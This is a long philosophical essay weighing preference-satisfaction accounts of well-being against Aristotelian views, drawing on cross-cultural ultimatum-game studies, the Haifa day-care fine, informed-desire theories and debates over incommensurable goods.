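Elster relies mostly on imagined cases, but researchers have also tested whether the way people live affects what they do when money is at stake. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another, who can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. If both cared only about money, the second player would accept any offer, so the first would offer almost nothing. Among university students, the average offer is usually 40–45%, and offers of 20% are rejected about half the time.

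Students around the world live in fairly similar ways, so Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, reported games from fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. The players did not know who their partners were, played once, and in most places divided at least a day's wages. Their fuller account, *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005), covers 564 pairs. No group behaved as the selfish model predicts, and average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Quichua of Ecuador and the Machiguenga of Peru to well over half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

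Rejections varied just as widely. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, although nearly half were for 30% or less, while the Hadza of Tanzania rejected 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often rejected even offers of more than half. A large gift there puts the receiver under an obligation, and Henrich and colleagues suggest that this made players anxious about generous offers. The researchers think players asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled and acted accordingly. The Orma of Kenya, for instance, called a related game by the name they use for village collections that fund schools and roads, and contributed generously.

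The researchers ranked the societies by how much people gained from working with others outside the family and by how much they relied on markets. Offers tended to be higher in societies that ranked higher on either measure. Together, the two measures explained 68% of the differences between group averages in the first analysis and 47% in the second, which used a broader index of market life. MacIntyre would expect offers to rise with the gains from cooperation. Lamalera's hunters go to sea in crews of a dozen or more and have to share what they catch, much like the Danish fishing families he admired.

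The result about markets is awkward for his view that markets teach people to satisfy their own preferences at others' expense. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, found it again in a second round with 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new. This time they measured market integration by the share of calories that people bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing for them. In communities where this share was 20 percentage points higher, people offered roughly 2 to 3.4 percentage points more. The pattern held even in the dictator game, where the second player must accept whatever the first gives, so fear of rejection cannot explain it.

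MacIntyre could reply that giving money to an anonymous stranger tests only one kind of conduct. Henrich reads low offers in small societies as a sign that people put their families and local networks before strangers, not that they are selfish. Someone might learn to treat strangers fairly in a market and still learn nothing there about what to do with her life. This is a reasonable defence of MacIntyre's view about the education of desire, but players who give a stranger nearly half the money don't seem to have learned the rivalry he describes.

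The studies cannot show whether markets make people fairer. Henrich and colleagues say they cannot tell cause from effect, and people who are already fair to strangers may find it easier to trade. Within most of the societies, wage workers offered no more than their neighbours, and Tsimane villages nearer the market town were no more generous than remote ones. Group membership mattered much more. The Achuar and Quichua live side by side in one Ecuadorian community and often intermarry. Although the researchers paired them at random, the Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%. This fits the view that people learn norms from their group, but not the idea that individuals' own market dealings reshape what they want.

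### Late parents in Haifa

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini 2000) is the best-known evidence that an institution can change behaviour. It reports a twenty-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind if they were late. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random charged 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The fine ended at the start of the seventeenth week.

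Before the fine, these six centres averaged 8 late arrivals each per week. They averaged about 16 while the fine was in force and nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell slightly, from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations for how parents responded to the fine. The fine may have changed how parents saw the teacher, from a generous person whose patience they should not abuse to someone selling a service they could buy as often as they liked. Alternatively, perfectly selfish parents might have behaved in the same way without any change in their preferences. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. When the manager announced a small fine, they learned that nothing worse was likely to happen, and they still knew this after the fine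 was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

The result may also be fragile. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) surveyed people about a version of the situation. Respondents said that fines would make them late less often, showed very little sign that fines displaced their concern for others, and returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than the behaviour of parents in Haifa, but a field study of ten centres in one city is weak support for a general claim about how prices affect people's motives.

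### Does studying economics make people less cooperative?

If people learn to maximise their own preferences, an economics course is a likely place to learn it. In 1981 the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported that economics graduate students put about 20% of their money into a fund that benefited the whole group, while other participants put in 49%. In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found a similar gap in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. About 60% of economics students refused to cooperate, compared with 39% of other students.

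These gaps might exist before students take any economics, because less cooperative people may be more likely to choose the subject. John Carter and Michael Irons found in 1991 that students just starting economics already differed from others in the ultimatum game. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier used records of whether University of Zurich students gave money to two university charities when they registered each semester. Economics students gave less often from the start, and studying economics did not widen the gap. More recently, Daniele Girardi and colleagues tested students before and after they took microeconomics courses, compared them with students who took none, and found no detectable effect on selfishness.

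Laboratory games may also exaggerate the gap. When Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen left stamped envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms, students returned 56% of those left in economics classes and 31% of those left in other classes. On the whole, self-selection explains these results better than training does. But one or two courses are a weak test of MacIntyre's claim, which is about what people learn from a lifetime in modern institutions.

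### Stable tastes and changed circumstances

In 1977 Becker and his Chicago colleague George Stigler argued that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, information and skill, and never by a change in tastes. They proposed to treat basic tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone. For example, someone who listens to a lot of music comes to want more of it because practice has made her better at appreciating it, so an hour of listening now gives her more of what she always wanted.

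This approach fits the version of the Haifa story in which parents merely learned that the centre would not expel their child. It could also explain why MacIntyre's young chess player, as his skill improves, gets more excitement from an hour at the board than from a bag of candy. But the assumption of stable tastes is as hard to test as Becker's assumption that people maximise, so such explanations are weak evidence for it. They also threaten MacIntyre's view less than they seem to, because his claim that the boy learned to see what chess has to offer is much the same as the explanation Stigler and Becker would give, that the boy acquired the skill to enjoy it.

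The first claim of the package is that people act to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences. The experiments refute the narrow version of this claim, on which people everywhere care only about their own gain. But Henrich and colleagues think economists can keep the model of the rational chooser, provided they stop assuming that preferences are independent of how people live. This supports MacIntyre's view that what people maximise depends on their society, but not his suspicion that only modern societies produce maximisers.

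Henrich and colleagues add that judgements in welfare economics become questionable if they treat preferences as fixed. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new road will benefit a remote village. If the road brings markets and the markets change what the villagers want, the answer may depend on whether the government uses their old preferences or their new ones. This makes the third claim difficult to apply, but it does not show that the claim is false, because ultimatum games do not measure whether the Machiguenga are better off when they get what they prefer.

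### Does a bad origin make a preference bad?

Every preference has causes. Ana may have taken up the cello because her school had a spare one, and the apprentices in a Florentine workshop came to love painting because their parents sent them there. If preferences counted for less whenever circumstances had produced them, preferences formed in good practices would count for less too. MacIntyre therefore can't object to preferences merely because markets produced them.

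Elster points out that a belief can come from wishful thinking and still be true, and even be well supported by the person's own evidence. A man may believe he is about to get a promotion only because he wants one, even though his record gives him good reason to expect it. Similarly, someone may come to prefer village life only because she cannot leave, and village life may still suit her very well. The origin of her preference gives us a reason to check whether village life is good for her, but we still need a way to check.

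Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes these from the rest. Suppose a hand injury ends Ana's career as a musician, and she comes to prefer teaching to performing. She knows that she would never have taught if she could still play. If she thinks this over and still stands by her preference, it would be strange to tell her that satisfying it does her no good. Elster's test might well count against her preference, because she now strictly prefers what she used to rank lower. That seems to be a defect in the test.

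Bruckner's proposal works well for Ana, who remembers performing and can compare the two. It works less well for Vasanti, who thought abuse was part of a woman's lot. She might have stood by her preference to stay, because the beliefs she would have used to appraise it came from the same upbringing as the preference. Preference theorists usually respond by asking what she would want if she were better informed. But information may not be enough if her upbringing also taught her that she matters little.

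The American philosopher Richard Arneson has asked which preferences it would be best to instil in people. Parents and teachers can't avoid this question by deferring to a child's preferences, because they help form those preferences. Designers of AI systems that change what their users want face the same question. If a girl grows up in a village where girls never go to school, and satisfying her preferences is all that is good for her, her parents seem to have a reason to raise her to want only what she will get.

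A preference theorist can say that this is the best they can do in a bad situation. The girl would be better off still if she longed for an education and got one, because satisfying a strong desire counts for more than satisfying a weak one. An Aristotelian should hesitate as well, since a girl who learns to value schooling and never gets any may spend her life frustrated and so fail to flourish.

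The two sides disagree more sharply if the girl's parents could raise her to want domestic service as passionately as she might have wanted an education. If both desires would be equally strong and equally well satisfied, and nothing else she wanted would be affected, the preference theorist has to call the two lives equally good for her. Nussbaum and MacIntyre would say that if she went into service, she would miss something every human being needs. Many preference theorists would probably prefer an education for their own daughters, but they could not justify this by saying that the girls would want it more.

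## Correcting mistaken preferences, and who judges what is good

Suppose the girl who grew up to love domestic service finds out in middle age what she missed by not going to school, and wishes she had gone. A preference theorist can then say that school would have been better for her without claiming that education is good for everyone. The theorist only needs a way to tell what she would want if she were not mistaken. Loeb (1995) traces this approach to two intuitions. One, which underlies the resonance requirement, is that a person's good must connect with what moves her. The other is that what moves people who know the facts is a better guide to their good than what moves them in ignorance.

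### Vivid facts and a well-informed adviser

The American philosopher Richard Brandt devised a procedure for correcting desires, which he rather misleadingly called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment, and sees which of her desires survive. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the information comes from logic, the science of her day and publicly accessible evidence. Nobody may praise her, reward her, use their prestige to influence her or put her in a relaxed mood, because any of these could bring in someone else's values. Someone who has hated all dogs since one bit her at the age of four might repeatedly picture how rarely dogs bite. If her hatred would fade, Brandt counts it as irrational. He called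 any desire that would survive the procedure rational, and proposed that philosophers say "rationally desired" instead of "good".

Some desires take hold so early and so firmly that no information would shift them. Brandt's definition counts these as rational, which he admitted may be surprising. Sennett objects that a man may know he has lost his family, friends and job through drinking, and still want a drink just as much. Sennett suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that information leaves unchanged. But that category might also include Ana's love of the cello, and we could then no longer use the theory to decide whether playing is good for her.

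In Railton's 1986 version, the corrected person acts as an adviser. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country, craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make this worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete knowledge of his own body, mind and circumstances, and who never reasons badly about how to get what he wants. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want to want if he were in Lonnie's place, and he picks clear fluids. We don't ask what he wants for himself, because his interests may differ from Lonnie's. For instance, he already has complete information, so he has no use for more. On this account, someone's good is roughly "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

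Railton adds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make the fluids good for him, and that the same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. An Aristotelian could say much the same about a good doctor's advice. But for Railton the relevant facts are about Lonnie in particular, including which new tastes he could acquire, rather than about what human beings in general need. What is good for someone with a very unusual constitution could therefore differ greatly from what is good for most people.

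### The man who counts grass

Rawls's grass counter is a man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. He supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls thought we would first look for another explanation, perhaps that the man counts grass to avoid dealing with people. But if he simply enjoys counting, and can't learn to enjoy anything else, Rawls accepted that a life centred on counting is good for him.

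More information wouldn't change the man's mind, since he already knows more about lawns than we do. Preference theorists therefore face a dilemma:

1. If we correct people's preferences with facts and logic alone, some preferences that look worthless or harmful may survive.
2. If we design the procedure so that those preferences don't survive, we must already have a way to tell which preferences are bad.
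3. We are then using that standard, and not the person's own preferences, to decide what is good for her.

Preference theorists can defend accepting the grass counter's preference. Railton allows that some people may need unappealing or even repulsive things to flourish. He would rather call a cruel desire immoral, or a philistine one aesthetically worthless, than deny that satisfying it could ever be good for anyone. Accepting the grass counter's preference is also humane, because stopping him from counting wouldn't help him. An Aristotelian can agree that counting is the best life open to him, but will add that he is unlucky because he can't enjoy friendship. The preference theorist has to say that he loses nothing by having no friends if he would never want them, however much he knew about them.

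The same verdict is harder to accept about people who want little because others have power over them. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, point out that someone living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, even if they know all the facts about it.

The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2005 that preference theorists have no good reason to correct preferences. A fresh battery can make a watch more accurate only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. Likewise, Enoch thought, correcting people's preferences makes sense only if people are trying to detect something that is already good.

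Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that someone who forms a desire under a false impression wants the option as she imagines it, not as it is. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage she wants is the one she pictures, which isn't available. Sobel compares correcting such a desire to testing which ice cream a person likes best. The testers can see why she should cleanse her palate between flavours without knowing which flavour she will prefer.

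This is a good answer to Enoch. It gives preference theorists a reason to correct factual mistakes without first deciding what is good, but no reason to correct anything else. The grass counter knows what counting grass is like. Vasanti likewise knew what life with a violent husband was like, and a clearer picture of it would not necessarily have changed her belief that abuse was part of a woman's lot. Preference theorists can therefore do without a separate standard of what is good only if they accept that some preferences most of us would call bad will survive correction.

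### Harsanyi's exclusions

Harsanyi corrected preferences but also judged them by a separate standard, since he excluded sadism and malice from social utility even when they were among a person's "true", fully informed preferences. He could have tried to classify malice as one of the strong emotions that prevent rational choice, so that it would never be a true preference. This would exclude the malice of a man in a rage, but not that of a calm and patient sadist.

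His appeal to general goodwill concerns what people owe each other, so he didn't need a theory of what is good for the sadist. But once he excludes some true preferences, the total no longer measures how far people get what they prefer. He mentions that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson had earlier tried to separate legitimate from illegitimate interests, and regrets that Nelson gave no clear test for telling them apart.

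Such a test would have to deal with more than malice. Sen and Williams, whose collection includes Harsanyi's paper, imagine a Mr A who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. Mr A may sincerely believe that the book would harm her. If we think his wish should count for little, that is presumably because what Ms B reads is her own business, which is a judgement about rights. Sen and Williams describe how two economists in the same collection handle such cases. James Mirrlees would ignore some of Mr A's unhappiness if Mr A could decide not to feel it. Peter Hammond revises the measure of utility to take account of rights, and concedes that the result "may bear little relation to individual preferences".

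### One adviser and many possible lives

So far we have assumed that an adviser could at least know all the facts. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable, and Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reached a similar conclusion. Some facts about a life are facts about what it is like to live it, and one person cannot learn them all. Sobel's example is the first kiss. To compare all of Ana's possible first kisses, an adviser would have to experience them one after another, and only one of them could be a first kiss.

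Even if the adviser could forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, she would by then no longer be much like any of the people who lived them, and it is unclear whose tastes she would use to compare the lives. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Rosati's version concerns character. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, explains that an adviser can easily choose between two ice creams because eating one doesn't change how the other tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is different, because a person must already have a certain kind of character to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that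 she would have no settled personality, and so nothing that could make her prefer one life.

Rosati also argues that we may have no reason to care what such an adviser wants. Suppose Ana likes to tell her friends their faults. Her adviser has to feel the friends' discomfort to understand it, and so wants Ana to stop. If Ana lacks empathy, this advice may mean no more to her than a chocolate lover's advice means to someone who hates chocolate. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) replies to a related argument of Rosati's by treating people's ideals as part of what already motivates them. This helps only if Ana would like to become more considerate.

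Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a similar problem for Railton. David is miserable in a foreign city and wants to turn on the radio, though it has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. If we can tell that David's adviser would recommend the festival only because we already know that music is good for David, the theory is circular. If we can tell because David already loves music, his good depends on his present attitudes, although Railton wanted it to be an objective fact. And if the adviser came to love music only by becoming fully informed, it is hard to see why David, who feels nothing for music, should follow his advice. This is a serious difficulty for Railton's realism, but most preference theorists already believe that David's good depends on his attitudes.

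Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also suggests repairing the account by asking what Ana would want if she knew everything *she* is capable of knowing. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Shemmer instead limits the adviser to wanting what Ana could rationally come to want based on information the adviser could reliably convey to her. Sobel himself still wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available.

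With this repair, the theory no longer depends on an impossible adviser, but it may not give a single answer. Ana might know as much as she can about both lives after ten years in the quartet and prefer the quartet, but if she had instead spent those years at the insurance company, she might know just as much and prefer the office. Railton allows that several options may be equally good for someone, but each of these Anas ranks her own life higher, and the theory gives us no reason to trust one more than the other.

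### Preferences as evidence

Hausman responds differently to the problems with informed preferences. He proposes that economists treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people, not as what makes it good, just as a patient's complaint of pain is evidence of an injury but isn't the injury itself. As Fumagalli quotes him, if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it, their preferences are reliable signs of what is good for them, whichever theory of welfare is true. Hausman admits that these conditions often fail to hold. When they do hold, an Aristotelian can rely on preferences as readily as anyone else.

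The proposal explains why information matters without appealing to an ideal adviser, since a well-informed person's preferences are better evidence of what is good for her. Fumagalli objects that we can't tell who is a good judge of her own good unless we have some idea of what that good is. Hausman answers that everyone knows that health, happiness and enjoyment usually make people better off, and that economists can use this knowledge without waiting for philosophers to agree. This knowledge is enough to decide whether a village wants clean water because clean water is good for it, but as Fumagalli says, it isn't enough where theories of welfare disagree. It wouldn't tell us whether Ana's calm preference for the insurance job is good evidence or a mistake.

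Fumagalli's own theory is less demanding than Harsanyi's or Railton's. In his theory, the preferences that count are those people can form from accurate information and careful judgement. He thinks it is a mistake to require complete information, so he doesn't need an adviser who has lived every possible life. He defends the theory against five objections.

Critics such as the economist Robert Sugden say psychology gives us no reason to believe in a perfectly rational chooser inside each person, whose preferences we could discover by removing errors. Fumagalli replies that the theory doesn't need one. Under a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, one option is clearly better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when she could have the first. If her choice varies with circumstances that shouldn't matter, the method leaves open which option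 is better, unless she has demonstrably misunderstood her options.

Another objection is that economists can't work out people's informed preferences, because people's choices conflict and there are several ways to resolve the conflicts. Fumagalli answers that the conflicts are rarely widespread enough to prevent this. In experiments, people who notice that their choices run in a circle are often willing to revise them. Economists can also test whether people have understood a choice, and where they can't find an exact preference, they can often find a range. If Ana would pay $20 or $30 for a concert ticket depending on how she is asked, we can still say that a $15 ticket is worth the price to her.

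Critics also complain that economists use "preference" both for patterns of choice and for states of mind. Fumagalli thinks that different notions suit different purposes, so defenders of the theory need not settle on one. Some critics suggest replacing preferences with more fundamental desires. He does not think this would help, because those desires may be vague, and philosophers disagree about which are fundamental and how they relate to a person's good.

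These replies are reasonable for economists who want a workable measure of welfare. They matter less to an Aristotelian, who agrees with Kraut that a properly informed preference for something isn't enough to make it good for a person. Fumagalli's reply to this objection is less convincing. He says that every theory faces disputed cases, and that informed people often prefer things that most theories count as good for them. But we would expect the same agreement if informed people were good at recognising what is good for them, as Hausman's proposal implies. Fumagalli also says that satisfying well-informed preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". But if we measure these payoffs by what people prefer, the argument assumes what it should prove, and any other measure relies on an independent standard of welfare.

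### Who may overrule a preference?

If preferences don't make things good, someone still has to judge what is good. Aristotle left this to people with practical wisdom, but no test shows who has it. People with power have usually found it easy to believe that others can't judge their own good. In the *Politics*, Aristotle himself claimed that natural slaves lack the ability to deliberate and that women have it but without authority, and he concluded that free men should rule both.

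John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave the classic argument against letting anyone make such judgements on an adult's behalf. Ana knows how she feels on the way to rehearsals and how much she worries about the rent. An official who wanted to keep her in the quartet would have to rely on what is usually good for cellists, and that may not be true of her. If he is wrong, she suffers for it and he doesn't, so he has less reason to notice the mistake and some reason to deny it. Even a wise and honest official would do harm by applying a sound general rule to someone it doesn't fit.

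Mill also thought that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, not because it is best in itself. Force can also destroy the good it is meant to secure. An official could make Ana attend rehearsals, but he couldn't make her care about them. MacIntyre should agree, since the child in his chess example gets none of the game's internal goods until he comes to care about it.

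This is a strong case against overruling people, but it doesn't support the preference account. Mill's argument about knowledge assumes that Ana can be right or wrong about what is good for her. Also, a theory of what is good for her doesn't settle who may act on it. Her friend may be correct that the quartet would be better for her and still have no right to hide the letter from the insurance company.

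Preference theorists need the same distinction. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to know what people "really" want can ignore what they actually say. Harsanyi's true preferences and Railton's adviser are open to this abuse, although neither author proposed it. Sugden and other economists have accused informed-preference theories of encouraging unjustified paternalism. On the simplest version of the account, people's actual preferences determine their good, so officials have less room to say that people are mistaken about it. But this version can't explain why we should tell Lonnie about the milk, except by saying that drinking it will frustrate his other desires.

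### Disagreement that lasts

People have argued about the good life since before Aristotle without settling the question. A monk and an entrepreneur may both be intelligent, honest and well informed, yet each may think the other is wasting his life. Lenman (2000), in *Preferences in their Place*, follows Rawls in holding that people who are "neither knaves nor fools" can disagree about such things indefinitely. Aristotelians face a further problem because they say that people need a good upbringing to see what is good. They can dismiss any critic as badly brought up, but the critic can say the same about them, and neither side has a test that the other accepts. It therefore seems arrogant for anyone to be confident of having the right answer, and wrong for a government to force one group's answer on the rest.

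Some people conclude that governments should treat everyone's values as preferences and satisfy as many as they can. Lenman replies that this is itself one of the disputed views. A Catholic who opposes a law because she thinks it unjust doesn't accept that her opinion should count only as one more preference. Lenman compares preferences with votes. A fair vote can make a law legitimate without making it right, and preferences can similarly be one of the things citizens consider when deliberating about policy.

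Doubts about objective values don't support the preference account either. Lenman himself thinks that when people call something good or bad, they express an attitude rather than report a fact. But someone who thinks it wrong to electrocute sheep thinks so because it hurts the sheep, not because he would prefer that nobody did it. So even on Lenman's view, his preferences don't make it wrong.

The argument from disagreement gives everyone a reason for modesty, including preference theorists, since philosophers also disagree about preference theory. MacIntyre accepts that no neutral judge can settle such disputes, and proposes two ways to settle them without one. In everyday life, he thinks, people correct each other's desires by deliberating as equals. The other three players can tell Ana that she is exhausted, not bored with music, and she can tell them that they have never taken her rent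 seriously. Nobody overrules her, because the correction succeeds only if she comes to see that it is right. This avoids the problem of the wise official, though the others have an interest in her staying.

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre proposed a different test for disputes between whole traditions. A tradition may run into problems that its members recognise but cannot solve with their own resources. If a rival tradition can solve these problems and explain why the first could not, members of the first have good reason by their own standards to accept that the rival is better. MacIntyre thought that Aquinas had done this by combining Aristotle's philosophy with Augustine's theology to solve problems that the followers of each could not.

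People do sometimes change their minds in this way. Singer gave up preference utilitarianism partly because of problems he came to recognise in it, but he became a hedonist, not an Aristotelian. A preference theorist might also see the dilemma about correction as a failure that Aristotelians can explain, since Aristotelians think information helps people by letting them see what is good. But Aristotelians have yet to show that being a good human being is good for the person who is one. Neither side has yet won the argument by MacIntyre's test.

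Nussbaum's answer to paternalism is more practical. She wants governments to secure capabilities that adults may decline to use. *Women and Human Development* lists ten, including affiliation, play and control over one's surroundings. A person with plenty of food can choose to fast, but a starving person has no such choice. A government could open better-paid work at the kiln to Jayamma without making her take it, and offer Vasanti a shelter and legal protection without making her leave her husband. It would have to judge these opportunities important, but it wouldn't have to decide how either woman should live.

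A list of opportunities is still a claim about what is good, and some people will reject it. Nussbaum hopes that citizens with very different religions and philosophies can each find their own reasons to support it, as Rawls hoped for his principles of justice. Such agreement seems realistic for health, but less so for educating girls in places where many parents oppose it. Nussbaum makes an exception for children, who she thinks should go to school whether or not they want to, because they need an education to make their own choices later. A girl who has been to school can still choose domestic service, but if her parents raise her only for service, she may never be able to choose anything else. Her parents might reply that school could make her discontented with the only work she is likely to find, and where that is true, schooling alone would not give her much of a choice.

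## Can different goods be ranked on one scale?

Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, and a government that can afford a clinic or a school, but not both, has to choose between two of them. Harsanyi would choose by adding up everyone's utilities, but people have such utilities only if their preferences are complete, meaning that they can compare every pair of options. Many Aristotelians suspect that some goods are too different to compare.

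### No common unit, or no ranking

Two claims lie behind this suspicion. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) calls goods incommensurable if no unit measures both of them, and incomparable if they have no ranking, not even as equals. The Pythagoreans found the first example of incommensurability in geometry. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. But the diagonal is longer, so two things can be ranked even if they lack a common unit. Aristotle similarly held that money cannot truly measure goods as different as a house and a pair of shoes, though it does so well enough for trade.

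Chang argues in the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject that the lack of a common unit for measuring goods is only a small problem for utilitarians, because one act can be morally better than another without being better by a precise amount, such as 2.34 units. It would be a bigger problem if options couldn't be ranked, since a person can't choose the best option if no option is best.

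Expected utility needs a unit, but the goods themselves need not share one, because von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the unit from a person's rankings of gambles. So an Aristotelian who admits that Ana can rank every option and every gamble consistently has conceded that one scale can represent her preferences. To resist the decision theorist, the Aristotelian has to argue that Ana has no ranking between some options or gambles.

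### A small pay rise

Suppose a medical school offers Ana a place. She knows a good deal about both lives, and she prefers neither the quartet to medicine nor medicine to the quartet. This might mean that she ranks them exactly equal. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that she doesn't:

1. Ana prefers neither the quartet to medicine nor medicine to the quartet.
2. She prefers the quartet with an extra $1,000 a year to the quartet as it is.
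3. She still doesn't prefer the quartet with the extra $1,000 to medicine.
4. If she had ranked the quartet and medicine exactly equal, the $1,000 would have tipped the balance.
5. So she didn't rank them equal, and her preferences contain a gap.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, contrasts such gaps with a choice between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. People have no preference between the pots, but they would prefer either one if it held an eleventh bill.

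The best-known version of the argument comes from Joseph Raz, who in 1986 compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Raz was writing about which career is better, which is harder to establish than which one someone prefers. Ana is a good authority on whether $1,000 would change her mind, but she could be wrong about whether it makes the quartet better than medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes several rival explanations of such cases.

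Donald Regan thinks that when we can't rank two careers, we are ignorant of how they compare. On his view, one is better or they are precisely equal, but the comparison involves too many considerations for us to tell which. Real choices often do involve ignorance. Ana, for example, has never worked a night shift on a ward. But this explanation is awkward for a preference theorist. If a life is good for Ana only because she prefers it, then once she knows what both lives are like, she has no further fact to discover about which is better for her.

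John Broome thinks the trouble is vagueness. If only the salary in medicine varies, Ana might clearly prefer the quartet when medicine pays $50,000 a year and clearly prefer medicine when it pays $200,000. Between those salaries there is a range in which neither career is clearly better. Broome argues that within this range "medicine is better" is neither true nor false, much as "he is bald" is neither true nor false of a man whose hair is thinning. He adds that the range may be wide and that the choices within it may matter a great deal. Raz, by contrast, thinks it is false that either career is better and false that they are equal, so the two are incomparable.

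Chang proposes a fourth relation, parity, besides better, worse and equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their achievements are too different to be exactly equal. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Since none of the usual three relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, Chang concludes that they are on a par.

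Chang's argument is weakest in its claim about small differences. It resembles the premise that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something less than a heap, which leads to an absurd conclusion when applied repeatedly. Even if Chang is right, decision theorists gain little. A single utility function cannot represent parity any more than it can represent a gap in the ranking, because it assigns numbers, and for any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal.

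### Higher goods

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor also argued against a single scale in *The Diversity of Goods* (1982), an essay in Sen and Williams's collection. Taylor thinks people see some ways of living as higher than others, not merely as containing more of the same thing. His examples include personal integrity, the Christian love that Mother Teresa tried to show the dying, and the liberation of people from domination. Nobody blames a person who lacks the goal of getting rich, but people who value integrity think anyone indifferent to it is cowardly or insensitive.

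Taylor imagines a man who sees no difference between his concern for the flowers in his garden and his concern for starving refugees, and helps each only as much as he feels interested at the time. A preference theorist can say that most of us rank the refugees far above the flowers. For Taylor, the man alarms us because the refugees have a claim on him regardless of how interested he feels, and the ranking leaves this out.

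Taylor suspects that utilitarians leave out such contrasts because they are hard to prove and harder to count. He compares utilitarians to a drunk who drops his key in a dark corner but looks for it under the street lamp because the light is better there. He also thinks that utilitarians themselves rely on such a contrast, since they admire people who face facts without comforting illusions and look down on those who don't.

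This is a persuasive account of how people think, but it supports incommensurability more than incomparability. Someone who calls integrity higher than comfort has already ranked them. Even if they put any amount of integrity above any amount of comfort, their ranking could still be complete. It would violate only the continuity axiom, as a Thomist's absolute prohibition on killing would. Higher goods don't always take priority, either. In one of Chang's examples, an emergency doctor could save more lives by working twenty hours a day instead of sixteen, but she hasn't misjudged the value of life if she goes home to a good dinner.

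Conflicts among the higher goods are more difficult. Comforting the dying may not have been the most useful thing to do in Calcutta, but Taylor thinks that, from another point of view, a dying person's need makes calculation irrelevant. Even so, he says each of us has to put such demands in some order because we have only one life in which to meet them, though he doubts that anyone ever finishes doing so.

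### Goods that nobody can add up

Two Catholic philosophers, John Finnis and Germain Grisez, developed a modern theory of natural law from Aquinas and drew a more radical conclusion. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), Finnis lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. The argument against adding them up runs roughly as follows:

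1. Each basic good is worth pursuing for its own sake, and none is merely a means to another or a form of it.
2. So if Ana spends an evening with a friend instead of a book, the friendship doesn't give her what she would have learned and something more besides.
3. To add such goods together, we would need some quantity that they all contain, and there isn't one.
4. So an instruction to produce the greatest total good is senseless, and not merely hard to follow.

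Finnis compares ranking different goods on one scale to adding together the size of a page, the number six and the mass of a book. He and Grisez conclude that no sum of benefits could justify deliberately destroying a basic good, for example by killing an innocent person.

The argument about addition is effective against anyone who accepts several basic goods and still wants to maximise their total. It is weaker against Harsanyi, who adds up the strengths of people's preferences rather than the goods themselves. Finnis would answer that the strength of a preference doesn't measure how good its object is. That may be right, but it brings back the dispute over whether preferences make things good, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

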